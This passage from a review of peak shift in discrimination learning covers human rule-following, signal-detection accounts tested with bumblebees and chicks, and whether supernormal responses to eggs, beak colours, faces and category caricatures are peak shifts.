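Lee and Livesey varied how useful the rule was. Their participants learned to tell apart two artists whose pictures were made of nine coloured circles. One artist's circles were slightly bluer and the other's slightly greener, and the circles also differed in size between the artists. The researchers told each person which of the two features to attend to. During the test, one group could apply a rule about that feature on every trial, and the other on only half the trials. The analysis included 184 people.

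The group with the reliable rule showed a rising gradient. In the other group, accuracy rose just beyond the training stimuli and then fell, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. A later, unplanned analysis found a clearer peak on trials immediately after one where the rule had not helped. After trials where it had helped, accuracy tended to keep rising. Since 77 of the 89 people in this group could identify the rule, knowing a rule evidently doesn't guarantee using it. Because the analysis was unplanned, its findings need to be replicated.

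Participants also rated how typical each picture was of the artist they chose. The group with the reliable rule was most accurate on the pictures it rated least typical. This is some of the best evidence that learners follow a rule, because people judging by similarity should have done worse on pictures that seemed unlike the ones they had learned.

### How an average can create a peak

A group's average response can peak beyond S+ even if no individual's does. Lee (2018) proposed in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* that this explains some human peak shifts. Suppose that half of a group rates stimuli by their similarity to S+, and the other half follows a rule. The numbers below are invented ratings, out of 100, of how likely an outcome is.

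| Participants | S+ | 1 step beyond | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 80 | 75 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| Rule | 60 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 75 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 50 |

Averaging a gradient that peaks at S+ with one that keeps rising produces what looks like a bounded shift. Averaging could also explain why training with S+ alone produces no shift. Without an S− for comparison, some people guess that greener colours bring the outcome and others guess that bluer ones do, so their gradients tend to cancel out.

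Lee tested the idea with blue-green circles. In the first experiment, 46 people learned that one colour usually led to a snack from a vending machine and a similar colour never did. Afterwards, 34 reported following a rule and 11 reported going by similarity. With so many rule followers, the average gradient barely fell at the extreme, and the evidence for a peak shift was weak. In the second experiment, the outcome was an electric shock, and 14 of the 33 participants followed a rule while 18 went by similarity. This more even mixture produced a clear bounded shift, as Lee had predicted.

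The people who used similarity gave their highest average rating to the colour just beyond S+ in both experiments, but it was not significantly higher than their rating of S+. A further statistical test moderately favoured no difference. With groups of 11 and 18 people, a small individual shift remains possible. The mixture explanation also does not fit well with Livesey and McLaren's 2009 results, where the peak appeared among people who could not name the rule. A mixture could have produced that peak only if some of them followed a rule they could not describe.

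In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) tested whether harder discriminations cause larger shifts, as Spence's theory generally predicts. They used 21 colours from green to blue, with S+ in the middle and S− two, four or six steps away. After exclusions, 157 people remained, divided almost equally among the three levels of difficulty. The easier discriminations produced the larger shifts.

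The researchers fitted two kinds of curve to each person's ratings, one that rose and levelled off and one that rose to a peak and then fell. Each kind was the best fit for 69 people, and the other 19 seemed to be guessing. The estimated probability of a rule-like curve was about 0.42 in the easy group and 0.66 in the hard group. A hard discrimination may force people to attend to the difference between the colours, which then becomes their rule.

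Among the people whose ratings fell again, the estimated peak was about half a step beyond S+ in the easy group, but about a quarter of a step from S+ towards S− in the hard group. This is a serious problem for the idea that people who use similarity learn as pigeons do, and that rules only hide peak shift in everyone else.

Adaptation-level theory predicts larger shifts from easier discriminations. S+ was three steps from the training average in the easy group and one step away in the hard group. If every trial counts equally, the theory predicts shifts of 1.4 and 0.5 steps, respectively, by the end of the test. The order is right, but both values are again too large. The theory also doesn't explain why the gradients were narrower after harder training.

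The researchers excluded people who failed to learn the discrimination, 40 of 92 in the hard group and 15 of 68 in the easy group, so the remaining hard group may have been unusually attentive. They report that including everyone did not change the shape of the gradients.

Lee and colleagues also asked participants whether each colour was the same as S+. Nearly all the shift in their answers came from people who had given rule-like ratings earlier. In the experiments with durations and tilted lines in *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, people also had to recognise S+, so a minority applying a rule could have shifted the average responses.

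### A network that needs no rule

An open-ended gradient does not prove that someone followed a rule, because Johnson and McLaren obtained both shapes of gradient from a simulated network that contains no rule. The network has ten input units, each tuned to a different colour, connected through ten intermediate units to two outputs that stand for the two keys. During training, it adjusts its connections to reduce its errors, much as Blough's model does.

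Two formulas determine how active an input unit becomes. If d is the distance between the colour shown and the unit's preferred colour, the unit's input I and activity A are:

I = v × exp(−0.8d²)

A = 2I / (I + 1)

The number v represents attention. When v is 0.2, a unit one step away from the best-matched unit is about 49 per cent as active, and a unit two steps away is 5 per cent as active. The second formula levels off as the input grows, so when v is 12 the best-matched unit is already near its maximum, and these percentages rise to 91 and 36. Extreme colours then activate many more of the units that the training colours activated.

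Johnson and McLaren trained the network with v at 0.2 and ran 100 simulated experiments with 100 participants each. When they tested it at the same setting, accuracy peaked just beyond the training colours and then fell. When they raised v to 12 without further training, accuracy no longer fell at the extremes. This resembles the change that Livesey and McLaren observed during testing, but Johnson and McLaren chose the settings by hand and did not try to match the human data closely.

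The simulation also helps with a problem for the rule view. People in the 2009 experiments received no feedback during the test, so someone who suddenly noticed the hues could just as easily have adopted the reverse of the correct rule. Yet accuracy stayed above chance. Johnson and McLaren suggest that people notice which key they already tend to press for bluer squares, a tendency learned by association, and infer the correct rule from it.

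The network doesn't explain what increases attention. The researchers acknowledge that standard theories of automatic attention predict that it would fall during a test without feedback, so they assume that people have some deliberate control over it. They do not claim that association alone produces the open-ended gradient.

In Lee and Livesey's study, typicality ratings fell more steeply in the group whose accuracy kept rising. This is a further difficulty for the idea that extreme pictures were easy to classify because they had come to seem more like the training pictures, since people should then have rated them as fairly typical.

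### Why a relation does not explain the pigeons

Hanson's pigeons are the clearest evidence against a simple relational rule in animals. A bird that had learned "the shorter wavelength is better" should have pecked at least as much at 530 nm as at 540 nm, but the birds trained with S− at 560 nm pecked much less at 530 nm. Procedure alone does not explain the contrast with people, since Blough's two-choice task for pigeons resembled the tasks people usually get.

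A mixture of strategies cannot explain Hanson's result either. It would require some birds to peak at 550 nm and others to respond more and more towards the extreme wavelengths. But nearly all the birds trained with an S− had individual peaks beyond S+, and their average response rate still fell towards the extreme.

Adaptation-level theory can predict that responding rises to a peak and then falls, but it predicts the wrong pattern across Hanson's groups. If the birds' running average moved to 550 nm during the test, birds trained with S− at 555 nm should have peaked at 547.5 nm, because S+ had been 2.5 nm below their training average. Birds trained with S− at 590 nm should have peaked at 530 nm, because S+ had been 20 nm below theirs. The theory therefore predicts a larger shift when S− is further from S+, which fits neither Hanson's reading of the data nor Gray's.

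Birds given Terrace's errorless training showed no peak shift. This is also hard to explain in relational terms, because they had the same two colours to compare as ordinarily trained birds.

Pigeons also show peak shift when the stimuli have no obvious relation to learn. Livesey and McLaren describe work by Wills and Mackintosh that used arrays of abstract shapes as stimuli. Arrays closer together in the series shared more shapes, but no simple word such as "greener" described the change. Pigeons and people both showed bounded shifts. In a later experiment by Oakeshott, the shift disappeared in pigeons when each shape kept a fixed position in the array. A simple theory of shared elements does not predict this, so the result is also a problem for the similarity view.

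One result from pigeons looks more like rule following. In 1998, Spetch and Cheng trained pigeons to respond after one duration (S+) and not after another (S−). According to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, the birds responded at a high rate to every duration closer to S+ and at a low rate to every duration closer to S−, so the gradient was a step with no peak beyond S+. Lee's rule followers produced a similar shape, with ratings that rose steeply between S− and S+ and changed little beyond S+. The pigeons may have sorted the durations into two categories, which would be closer to following a rule than anything in Hanson's data.

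## The view that the shift is a sensible response to uncertainty

Responding most to a stimulus that has never brought food can be sensible if the animal is unsure what it is looking at. A colour that seems to lie beyond S+ is less likely to be a misjudged S− than a colour that seems to match S+ exactly, so it may be the safer choice.

In *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005) develop this idea using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how best to decide between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy. They attribute the shift to uncertainty about what the stimuli look like, how common each one is, and how much each is worth.

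### Weighing the odds

Suppose a bee feeds on one kind of flower that holds nectar (S+) and meets a similar kind that holds none (S−). On a colour wheel measured in degrees, where 120 is green and higher numbers are bluer, the flowers with nectar average 120 and those without average 140. Flowers of each kind vary in hue, and the bee's eye adds some error, so the hues the bee perceives form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

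If both kinds are equally common, the probability that a flower of perceived hue x is a good one is the height of the good flowers' curve at x, divided by the combined height of both curves:

P(good) = f₊(x) / (f₊(x) + f₋(x))

Heights here are fractions of each curve's maximum. At 130 degrees, halfway between the two averages, both curves have a height of 0.88, so the probability that a flower is good is 0.50. At 120 degrees, the good-flower curve has a height of 1.00 and the bad-flower curve 0.61, which gives a probability of 0.62. At 110 degrees, beyond S+, the heights are 0.88 and 0.32, which gives 0.73. The probability is higher at 110 degrees than at 120 because good flowers are only slightly less common there, while bad flowers are much less common.

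The calculation changes if one kind of flower is more common. When bad flowers outnumber good ones by three to one, f₋ is multiplied by three, and the probability falls to 0.35 at 120 degrees and 0.48 at 110 degrees.

Whether the bee should land also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. If it gains b from a good flower and loses c from a bad one, it should land when P(good) is greater than c / (b + c). With equal numbers of good and bad flowers, and b equal to c, it should accept any hue below 130 degrees. If c is twice b, P(good) must be above two thirds, so the bee should accept only hues below about 116 degrees and refuse a flower that looks exactly like the average good one.

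Less uncertainty weakens this effect. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees instead of 20 and the penalty for choosing a bad flower stays the same, the cut-off moves back to about 127 degrees, and the average good flower becomes acceptable again.

### Why responding should fall again

As it stands, the theory does not predict the bounded shift of Hanson's pigeons. When the two curves are equally wide, every 10 degrees away from S− multiplies the odds of a good flower by 1.65, without limit. A bee that responded in proportion to the probability would therefore show an open-ended shift, while one that used a strict cut-off would accept everything beyond it equally.

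One way to bring responding down is to assume that the world also contains other things. The last column below adds a third kind of flower, which holds no nectar and occurs equally often at every hue, so its curve is flat, with a height of 0.3.

| Perceived hue | P(good) with two kinds of flower | P(good) with a third kind |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 120 (S+) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
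| 100 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

The probability now peaks at about 105 degrees and then falls, because a flower far from both familiar kinds is probably neither. Even without a third kind, the probability can peak if the bad flowers vary more than the good ones. With standard deviations of 30 degrees for the bad flowers and 20 for the good, the peak is at 104 degrees. If the good flowers vary more, the probability keeps rising towards the extreme.

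The theory is compatible with both bounded and open-ended shifts. Which one it predicts depends on what the animal expects to find outside its experience, which an experimenter cannot observe directly.

### Tests with bumblebees

Lynn and colleagues tested their account with bumblebees and artificial flowers, some of which mimicked the colour of more rewarding ones. When they changed the abundance of the flowers, the distribution of colours and the reward for a visit, the bees came to prefer novel colours that carried less risk of a mistake. *Flowers help bees cope with uncertainty* (Leonard, Dornhaus and Papaj, 2011) reports that the bees' preference also shifted more when the rewarded colour varied more.

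Leonard and colleagues then asked whether scent would make bees surer of a flower's colour and so reduce the shift. They trained 41 bumblebees to land on paper flowers with a hue of 120 degrees (S+) and avoid flowers with a hue of 140 (S−). Half of the S+ flowers held sugar water and half of the S− flowers held salt water, which bees dislike. The rest held plain water. The flowers were also scented for 22 of the bees, with peppermint on one colour and clove on the other. Another 39 bees trained on S+ alone, some with scent and some without. In the test, every bee met 36 flowers in nine hues from 80 to 160 degrees, all holding plain water. When the test flowers were scented, each hue came equally often with peppermint and clove.

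Without scent, bees trained with both an S+ and an S− landed most often at 110 degrees, and 62 per cent of their landings were at hues below 120, compared with 41 per cent for bees trained on S+ alone. With scent, bees trained with both landed equally often at 110 and 120 degrees, and 53 per cent of their landings were below 120, compared with 44 per cent for bees trained on S+ alone. An inborn preference does not explain the shift, because untrained bees landed most often at 160 degrees, in the opposite direction.

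The evidence that scent reduced the shift is weaker than this contrast suggests. The shift was statistically significant without scent and just short of significant with it, which doesn't establish that the two differ. When the researchers directly compared the effects of training with and without scent, they found no significant difference in landings on S+ or in the average hue chosen. They found a significant difference only in landings at the four hues below 120.

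Learning could also explain the result. The two colours had different scents in training, which made the flowers less alike, so less inhibition should have spread from S− to S+. But the bees landed about equally often on both scents in the test, so they don't seem to have relied on scent to tell the flowers apart. They did learn faster with scent, in 38 landings on average instead of 47, and the researchers suggest that scent drew the bees' attention to colour or signalled that they were looking at food.

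Experiments on floral mimicry give mixed support to the idea that bees weigh base rates and payoffs. Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry*, found that mimicry worked largely regardless of how common the mimics and the flowers they imitate were, contrary to signal detection theory. In *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry*, the penalty for a mistake did not affect how often bees visited imperfect mimics. *Bees attend primarily to costs, not benefits* reports the finding in its title from another signal-detection experiment, so bees may behave only partly as the theory predicts.

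Payoffs may also explain a result in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*. After training, 15 bumblebees drank a drop of sugar water sweeter than the training flowers' nectar, and 16 others got nothing. In their next 20 visits, the bees that had the drink visited the colour next to S+ on the S− side about 1.6 more times than the others did. They visited the colour just beyond S+ about 1.5 fewer times, though this difference fell just short of significance.

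A bee that expects richer food should take more risks, which would explain the extra visits on the side of S− but not the fewer visits beyond S+, where the flowers are still the safest. But the study counted a fixed number of visits, so more visits to one colour meant fewer to others. The researchers preferred an explanation based on Spence, in which the drink narrowed the spread of inhibition around S−. When they trained bees on S+ alone, the drink made no difference, which fits both explanations.

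### Chicks and the perceptual ruler

With a fixed amount of noise, moving S− closer to S+ should increase the shift. In the flower example, if the harm from a bad flower is twice the benefit from a good one, the cut-off lies 4 degrees beyond S+ when S− is at 140 and 23 degrees beyond it when S− is at 130.

Baddeley and colleagues found the opposite in their 2007 experiments, where chicks showed a smaller peak shift after learning a fine colour discrimination than after a coarse one. The bumblebees in the 2023 sugar-water study behaved similarly. In a further experiment, the researchers moved S+ one colour closer to S−, and the bees chose S+ more than any other colour, showing no shift. Lee and colleagues also found larger shifts in people after easier discriminations.

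Baddeley and colleagues suggest that experience sets the scale of an animal's "perceptual ruler", so that a chick that has had to learn a fine distinction treats small differences in colour as important. In the flower example, this means the animal assumes that each kind of flower varies less. If moving S− to 130 also halves the assumed standard deviation to 10 degrees, the cut-off lies only 2 degrees beyond S+, half the original shift.

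Two of the chicks' other results support this explanation. Fine training had a similar effect along a colour range at right angles to the one that separated the training colours, as expected if the chicks had changed their ruler for colour generally. In the last of the four experiments, further experience quickly changed how the chicks generalized. However, a theory with an adjustable ruler can fit larger or smaller shifts unless someone measures the ruler independently.

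In their Bayesian model, the learner starts with expectations and revises them as evidence comes in. This gives a less arbitrary reason for responses to weaken at the extremes than the third kind of flower did. In a framework by Tenenbaum and Griffiths, a learner considers which ranges of stimuli might share the same consequence. Many plausible ranges include colours close to the examples, but few include distant ones. *Colour generalization by domestic chicks*, by Baddeley, Osorio and Jones, tested this with chicks trained on one or two colours. As the framework predicts, the chicks did not extend their preference beyond the training colours on the line from red to yellow.

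A Bayesian model does not necessarily produce a peak shift. Scholtyssek, Osorio and Baddeley (2016), in *Color generalization across hue and saturation in chicks*, trained pairs of chicks to find food in orange paper cones and ignore cones of another colour. They tested one chick from each of 24 pairs with both training colours and two colours in between. In their model, the expected chance of food is highest at the rewarded colour and falls with distance from it, at a rate estimated from the chicks' choices. Chicks generalized equally far along differences in hue and in saturation, the vividness of a colour. But the peak at the rewarded colour is built into the model, and the test included no colours beyond it that could have revealed a shift.

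### When evolution sets the costs

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, applied similar reasoning to natural selection, which can shape a preference without the animal having to learn which errors are harmful. If errors on one side of the natural object do more harm than errors on the other, selection favours a preference shifted towards the side where errors do less harm. Selection here corresponds to the experimenter's training, with the more harmful errors in the role of S−. Derenne and colleagues list Staddon among those who have used peak shift to explain supernormal preferences.

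For example, suppose birds inherit a preferred egg size with some random variation, and selection can move the average. Suppose also that a bird loses three times as many offspring for each millimetre its preference is too small as for each millimetre it is too large, perhaps because undersized eggs seldom hatch. The birds lose the fewest offspring overall when a quarter of them prefer eggs that are too small and the rest prefer eggs that are too large. If the variation follows a bell curve, the average preference is then 0.67 standard deviations above the real size of the eggs.

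That bias is modest and bounded. But if oversized eggs never occur in nature, preferring them does no harm, so selection does not limit the preference. A bird's response to a giant dummy egg then depends on how its preference works, since its ancestors never faced the choice.

The argument also needs evidence, in each case, that erring in one direction did more harm than erring in the other. It is fairly easy to imagine why a very small egg would be a poor use of a parent's effort, but harder to say why ringed plovers should have suffered more from accepting eggs with too little contrast than from accepting eggs with too much.

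### The cost of looking closely

Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people choose how closely to examine their options, because close examination takes effort. A poster abstract from a 2023 retreat of Caltech's Chen Institute derives peak shift from this theory. The abstract appears under Surya Hari's name and the title of an unrelated project, *Task Switching Differentially Perturbs Neural Geometry*.

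The main assumption is that similar things are harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, proposed a measure of information cost that reflects this. The older standard measure doesn't depend on how similar the options are. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), which applies Hébert and Woodford's approach to perceptual choices between two options, cites an experiment by Dean and Neligh that supports the assumption. People told dissimilar stimuli apart better than similar ones, even when telling them apart made the same difference to their payoff.

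A simple example shows how uncertainty could lead to a preference for exaggeration. The best object is worth 10, a lookalike is worth nothing, and an exaggerated version of the best object is worth 8. After a quick look, what seems to be the best object is actually the lookalike 30 per cent of the time, so choosing it is worth 7 on average. If the exaggerated version is never confused with the lookalike, the exaggerated version is the better choice. A closer look could raise the value from 8 to 10, but is worthwhile only if the effort subtracts less than 2.

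Unlike the other accounts, this one suggests a test. If every object were worth ten times as much, the closer look would gain 20 instead of 2, so people should make the effort and stop preferring the exaggerated version. The Caltech researchers ran an experiment in which people chose between stimuli that varied in warmth and competence, but the abstract gives no results.

### Whether this view competes with theories of learning

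Lynn and colleagues call their approach functional because it explains what an animal gains from the shift. This explanation is compatible with either Spence's or Blough's, which describe how training produces the shift. An animal could follow a simple learning rule that usually leads to good choices, without calculating any probabilities.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model is a good example. Suppose that random noise affects every receptor independently, with the same variance σ². The logarithm of the odds that a pattern of activation s came from S+ rather than S− is then:

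log odds = d(s) / σ² + a constant

Here d(s) is the model's measure of preference, the overlap of s with S+ minus its overlap with S−. An animal that worked as the model describes would therefore rank stimuli in exactly the order that is optimal under signal detection theory for that kind of noise. In this case the functional account explains why the mechanism would be useful, so evidence for one is no reason to reject the other.

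Staddon also gave both kinds of explanation. In a textbook chapter, Staddon derives peak shift from competition for time between pecking and the other things a pigeon does while no food is available. S+ encourages pecking, S− encourages the other activities, and stimuli that resemble both partly encourage each. More time on one leaves less for the other, so pecking depends on a weighted difference between similarity to S+ and similarity to S−. This is close to Spence's formula, but in Staddon's version the competition also makes the response curve taller, which Staddon identifies with behavioural contrast.

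The accounts do conflict if the functional one is meant to describe what animals compute. Errors of perception cannot explain why Hanson's birds preferred 540 nm when S+ was at 550 nm and S− was at 590 nm, because the birds could hardly have confused those two colours. Uncertainty about which colours bring food might explain it, but then the theory depends on the bird's expectations rather than on noise in its perception.

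The experiments by Yarczower and colleagues test this view more directly. The shift depended on the difference in pecking rates between the two stimuli, whereas a calculated response to payoffs should have depended on the difference in reward. Terrace's errorless training also gave pigeons a reason to be cautious near S−, yet it produced no shift.

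## Whether supernormal responses in animals and people are peak shifts

Even if one of these explanations of peak shift is right, the plovers' preference for black and white eggs may not be a case of it. In a 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist compared gradients from psychologists' training experiments with gradients from ethologists' tests, including tests of inherited responses. They found no difference in principle between the biases that psychologists call peak shift and those that ethologists call supernormal stimulation. They attribute both to interference between a stimulus that calls for a response and a similar one that does not.

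Similar curves are only modest evidence of a shared cause. Lee's experiments on human learners showed that a mixture of two strategies can produce an average curve that looks just like a peak shift. The agreement also depends partly on how "supernormal" is defined. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's 1999 overlap model, a stimulus is supernormal if its d is higher than that of S+, so a louder noise can qualify without any S−.

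Read broadly, the claim that supernormal responses are peak shifts means only that inherited and learned responses extend to new stimuli in the same ways. Peak shift explains supernormal responses only if the claim is read more narrowly, to mean that an animal prefers an exaggerated object because the animal or its ancestors had to avoid responding to a similar stimulus (the S−). This narrower claim requires an S− in every case.

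### Inborn recognition and cues that add up

The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen had an older explanation that doesn't require an S−. They held that animals have innate releasing mechanisms, which trigger a particular behaviour when the animal perceives certain simple cues. The effects of separate cues add up, so a dummy with more or stronger cues than the real object draws a stronger response.

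The best-known example is the herring gull chick, which pecks at a red spot on its parent's yellow bill to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the end than at a parent's bill. Chicks start pecking as soon as they hatch, before they could have learned that some bill-like objects bring no food.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, a prominent supporter of peak shift who argues that art exploits it, treats the chicks' response to the rod as a separate principle in Scientific American's *Extreme Function* (2010). He says that the rod does not exaggerate any obvious feature of the bill, and that the response probably comes from a quirk in how the chick's brain detects red contours. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested instead that the preference suits the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees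 the bill. If so, the rod may simply resemble what the chick normally sees.

Herring gulls also provided the most thorough test of the ethologists' ideas. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999), Tinbergen's group in Leiden studied them between 1935 and 1949, and a group in Groningen under Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent studied them over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Baerends and Drent found that the size, shape, colour and speckling of a dummy egg had separate, additive effects on its appeal. But they rejected the innate releasing mechanism as an explanation and proposed their own model.

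Their finding about addition is consistent with Ghirlanda and Enquist's account. In the overlap model, d is a weighted sum of receptor activities, so the effects of features that act on different receptors also add up.

### Natural selection in place of training

Ghirlanda and Enquist can answer the objection about untrained animals by appealing to natural selection. In their 1999 model, either evolution or learning can produce a strong response to S+ and a weak one to S−, and the model predicts responses to new stimuli in the same way in both cases. Staddon's argument about harmful errors gives a reason why selection would produce such a bias.

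This answer makes the identity claim harder to test. Researchers can usually only guess what an animal's ancestors had to reject, and an ingenious theorist could find a suitable S− for almost any preference. Such a guess supports the claim only if it also predicts a preference that nobody has yet measured.

Comparing species could provide such a test. If a preference is an inherited peak shift, a related species whose ancestors had to reject something on the opposite side of S+ should have the opposite preference. When young animals learn the response, raising them with S+ and S− swapped is a faster test. If the preference does not reverse, it more likely comes from how the animal's senses work. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a 2019 review, distinguishes between biases that arise from discrimination learning and biases that begin in the sense organ or in later stages of perception.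 Both kinds can make an animal favour an exaggerated signal.

Some researchers have applied the term peak shift where there is no S−. *Structural Imbalance Promotes Behavior Analogous to Aesthetic Preference in Domestic Chicks* (2012) reports that chicks pecked more at misaligned patterns, although they had never seen prey with such patterns. The paper suggests that this may be a peak shift, in the sense of a preference for an exaggerated version of something familiar. Every supernormal response is a peak shift by that definition, so calling one a peak shift doesn't explain it.

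### Eggs and the ground they lie on

Ghirlanda and Enquist propose that the S− for the ringed plovers is the background of the nest, since a bird gains nothing by trying to incubate the ground. Plovers lay their eggs on brownish-grey sand or gravel. The normal egg has patches lighter than the ground and speckles that are darker. An egg with white patches and black speckles differs from the ground in the same two ways, but to a greater degree.

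Suppose the ground activates every receptor at 0.5, and a normal egg activates receptors at 0.7 where its shell is light and at 0.3 where it has speckles. With one receptor for the light shell and one for the speckles, d is 0.2 times the shell receptor's activity minus 0.2 times the speckle receptor's activity.

| Egg | Shell | Speckles | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| White with black speckles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
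| Normal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Plain, the colour of the ground | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Dark with light speckles | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.08 |

Koehler and Zagarus compared only the first two eggs. Comparing the last two would better distinguish peak shift from a general liking for contrast. A bird that merely likes contrast should prefer the dark egg with light speckles to the plain one, but Ghirlanda and Enquist predict the reverse.

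The evidence from herring gulls is much richer. Baerends and Drent placed two dummy eggs on a nest's rim and recorded which one the gull rolled into the nest.

| Feature | What the gulls preferred | Does the preference need an S−? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger dummies, up to twice the normal length, with a weaker pull towards normal size | No |
| Brightness | The lighter of two greys, although white was not reliably preferred to darker shades | No |
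| Speckling | More, smaller and darker speckles on a lighter shell | Possibly |
| Colour | Green, then brown, yellow, blue and red | Probably |

Preferences for size and brightness cannot show whether supernormal responses are peak shifts, because both are close to intensity dimensions. A bigger or lighter egg activates more receptors, or activates them more strongly, so a gull could prefer it without ever having had to reject anything. Baerends and Drent attributed the weaker pull towards normal size to fear of the largest dummies. If so, the gulls' response to size would reflect a conflict between two motives, unlike the decline in responding in a bounded shift.

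Colour is more promising, since the gulls preferred green to brown even though most real eggs have a brownish shell. Ghirlanda and Enquist interpret this as a peak shift away from the nest background. That would require brown to lie between the background colour and green, so a nest surrounded by green vegetation would fit poorly as the S−. The order of preference is also hard to explain with a single gradient, because yellow lies between green and brown in hue, yet the gulls liked it less than either. Differences in brightness between the paints may account for that.

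Baerends decorated roughly 200 fake eggs to test what gulls respond to. In the detailed results, the least attractive colours made some gulls stop incubating, and a green dummy with dense dark speckles, one and a half times the size of a real egg, was clearly more attractive than real eggs. These results are hard to reconcile with a popular account from the University of Groningen, which reports that the gulls cared mainly about shape and size and little about colour or dots.

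So the S− is only a supposition for both species of bird. It would be fairly easy to test in gulls, because experience affects their choices. Gulls that had incubated an odd dummy later preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference. An experimenter could change the colour of the ground around the nests and see whether the preferred egg colour changed. But if the preference is inherited, the new ground colour might have no effect within a bird's lifetime, and only a comparison between species could test the supposition.

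### Zebra finches and the other parent

Zebra finches are a much better case, because researchers can control the S−. Young finches learn from their parents what a mate looks like, which is called sexual imprinting. Adult males normally have red beaks and females orange ones. For a young male, the mother is therefore the S+ and the father is a plausible S−, and for a young female the roles are reversed.

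The preferences of ordinary zebra finches fit this well. In 1987 Burley and Coopersmith reported that males prefer females with relatively light, orange beaks, while females prefer males with dark red beaks, including beaks redder than any known in captive birds. But these preferences could also be inborn, and only changing the parents' colours can show whether the young birds learned them.

Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a 1995 study by Vos in which males preferred a beak colour that differed from their father's even more than their mother's did. In 2006, ten Cate, Verzijden and Etman tested for such a shift. According to the University of Maryland's summary of *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, they used nail polish to paint the beaks of white zebra finches that were raising broods. In one group the mother's beak was orange and the father's red,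 and in the other the colours were reversed. When the sons were mature, each met eight females with painted beaks. Some had the parents' colours, while others had a purer orange or red than either parent. The researchers counted the songs the males directed at each female.

Sons sang more to females with their mother's beak colour than to those with their father's, and even more to females whose beaks exaggerated the mother's colour. They sang little to females that matched or exaggerated the father's. Because the exaggeration they preferred depended on which parent had which colour, an inborn liking for red or orange cannot explain the result. The researchers identified and controlled the S−, which nobody has done for the eggs. However, the father's role as S− comes from imprinting rather than training by the experimenters, since nobody withheld a reward when a young male approached his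 father.

The researchers also painted large differences onto the parents' beaks, and the natural differences in wild and captive populations may have much less influence. The Max Planck Society's *Fathers are no role models* (2010) describes a study of more than 350 zebra finches in which neither genes nor early rearing determined which type of male a female preferred. That study tested females choosing among males, so it doesn't contradict the experiment with painted mothers. But it suggests that imprinting on a parent explains little of the variation in female finches' normal preferences.

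### Human faces

Researchers have also used peak shift to explain what people find attractive. In 2002 Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist trained chickens to respond to an average human female face and not to an average male face, or the reverse. They then showed the birds a range of more masculine and more feminine faces. The chickens' preferences agreed with university students' sexual preferences for the same faces. The researchers concluded that such human preferences come from general properties of nervous systems, and that no special adaptation for judging faces is needed to explain them.

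The chickens' S− is known because the experimenters chose it, while the students' S− is only assumed. The students have spent their lives telling men from women, which is arguably a long course of discrimination training, but nobody controlled that experience or compared them with people who lacked it. The experiment shows that discrimination training is enough to produce the preference in chickens. People could have acquired the same preference in another way, such as through selection for choosing healthy mates.

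The Behaviorist Book Club's summary of Derenne's (2010) *Shifts in postdiscrimination gradients within a stimulus dimension* describes an experiment in which college students learned to pick the more symmetrical of two otherwise identical faces. The students then judged faces that varied in small steps of symmetry, and their preference shifted beyond the face they had learned to choose.

In this experiment the S− is known and the learners are human, so peak shift can evidently alter which faces people pick. It is less clear whether peak shift explains the ordinary liking for symmetrical faces. The students presumably had that liking before the experiment, and it would have pushed their choices in the same direction as the training. Rewarding a group for picking the less symmetrical face would separate the two influences. Symmetry also has a limit, because no face can be more than perfectly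 symmetrical.

### Categories and their caricatures

A related effect appears when people learn to sort objects into categories. They often come to see an extreme member as the best example of its category, especially when they learned the category by contrast with another. Psychologists call this extreme member a caricature.

When people learn categories, a contrasting category acts much like an S−. Silliman and Kurtz (2021), in *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, describe earlier work by Davis and Love in which people learned contrasting categories and then tried to produce an average member of one. Their attempts differed from the true average in the direction away from the other category. Levering and Kurtz found that with only two categories along a dimension, people favoured extreme members as typical. When a category lay between two others, people favoured members near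 its middle, much as a peak stays at S+ when there is an S− on each side.

Those studies mostly used objects that people had seen in training. Silliman and Kurtz asked whether the best example could lie beyond the training range. Students sorted squares of different sizes and shades into two made-up writing systems, with feedback, over 100 trials. Shade was the useful feature, but the categories overlapped, and by the end the students were right about 70 per cent of the time. Then, without feedback, they chose the more representative square in pairs from the same category.

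Each important pair contained one new square within the training range and another lighter or darker than any training square in its category. Of the 65 students in the analysis, 54 chose the more extreme square for one category and 55 for the other. This looks very much like a supernormal response in which the experimenters supplied the S−.

The result does not show that the preference for more extreme squares has a limit. Learners may store a typical member of each category and shift it away from the other category to reduce mistakes. A square far enough beyond the training range should then start to seem less typical. Or learners may remember the boundary between the categories and treat distance from it as a sign of membership, in which case the most extreme square is always the best example. Silliman and Kurtz consider both explanations compatible with their findings.

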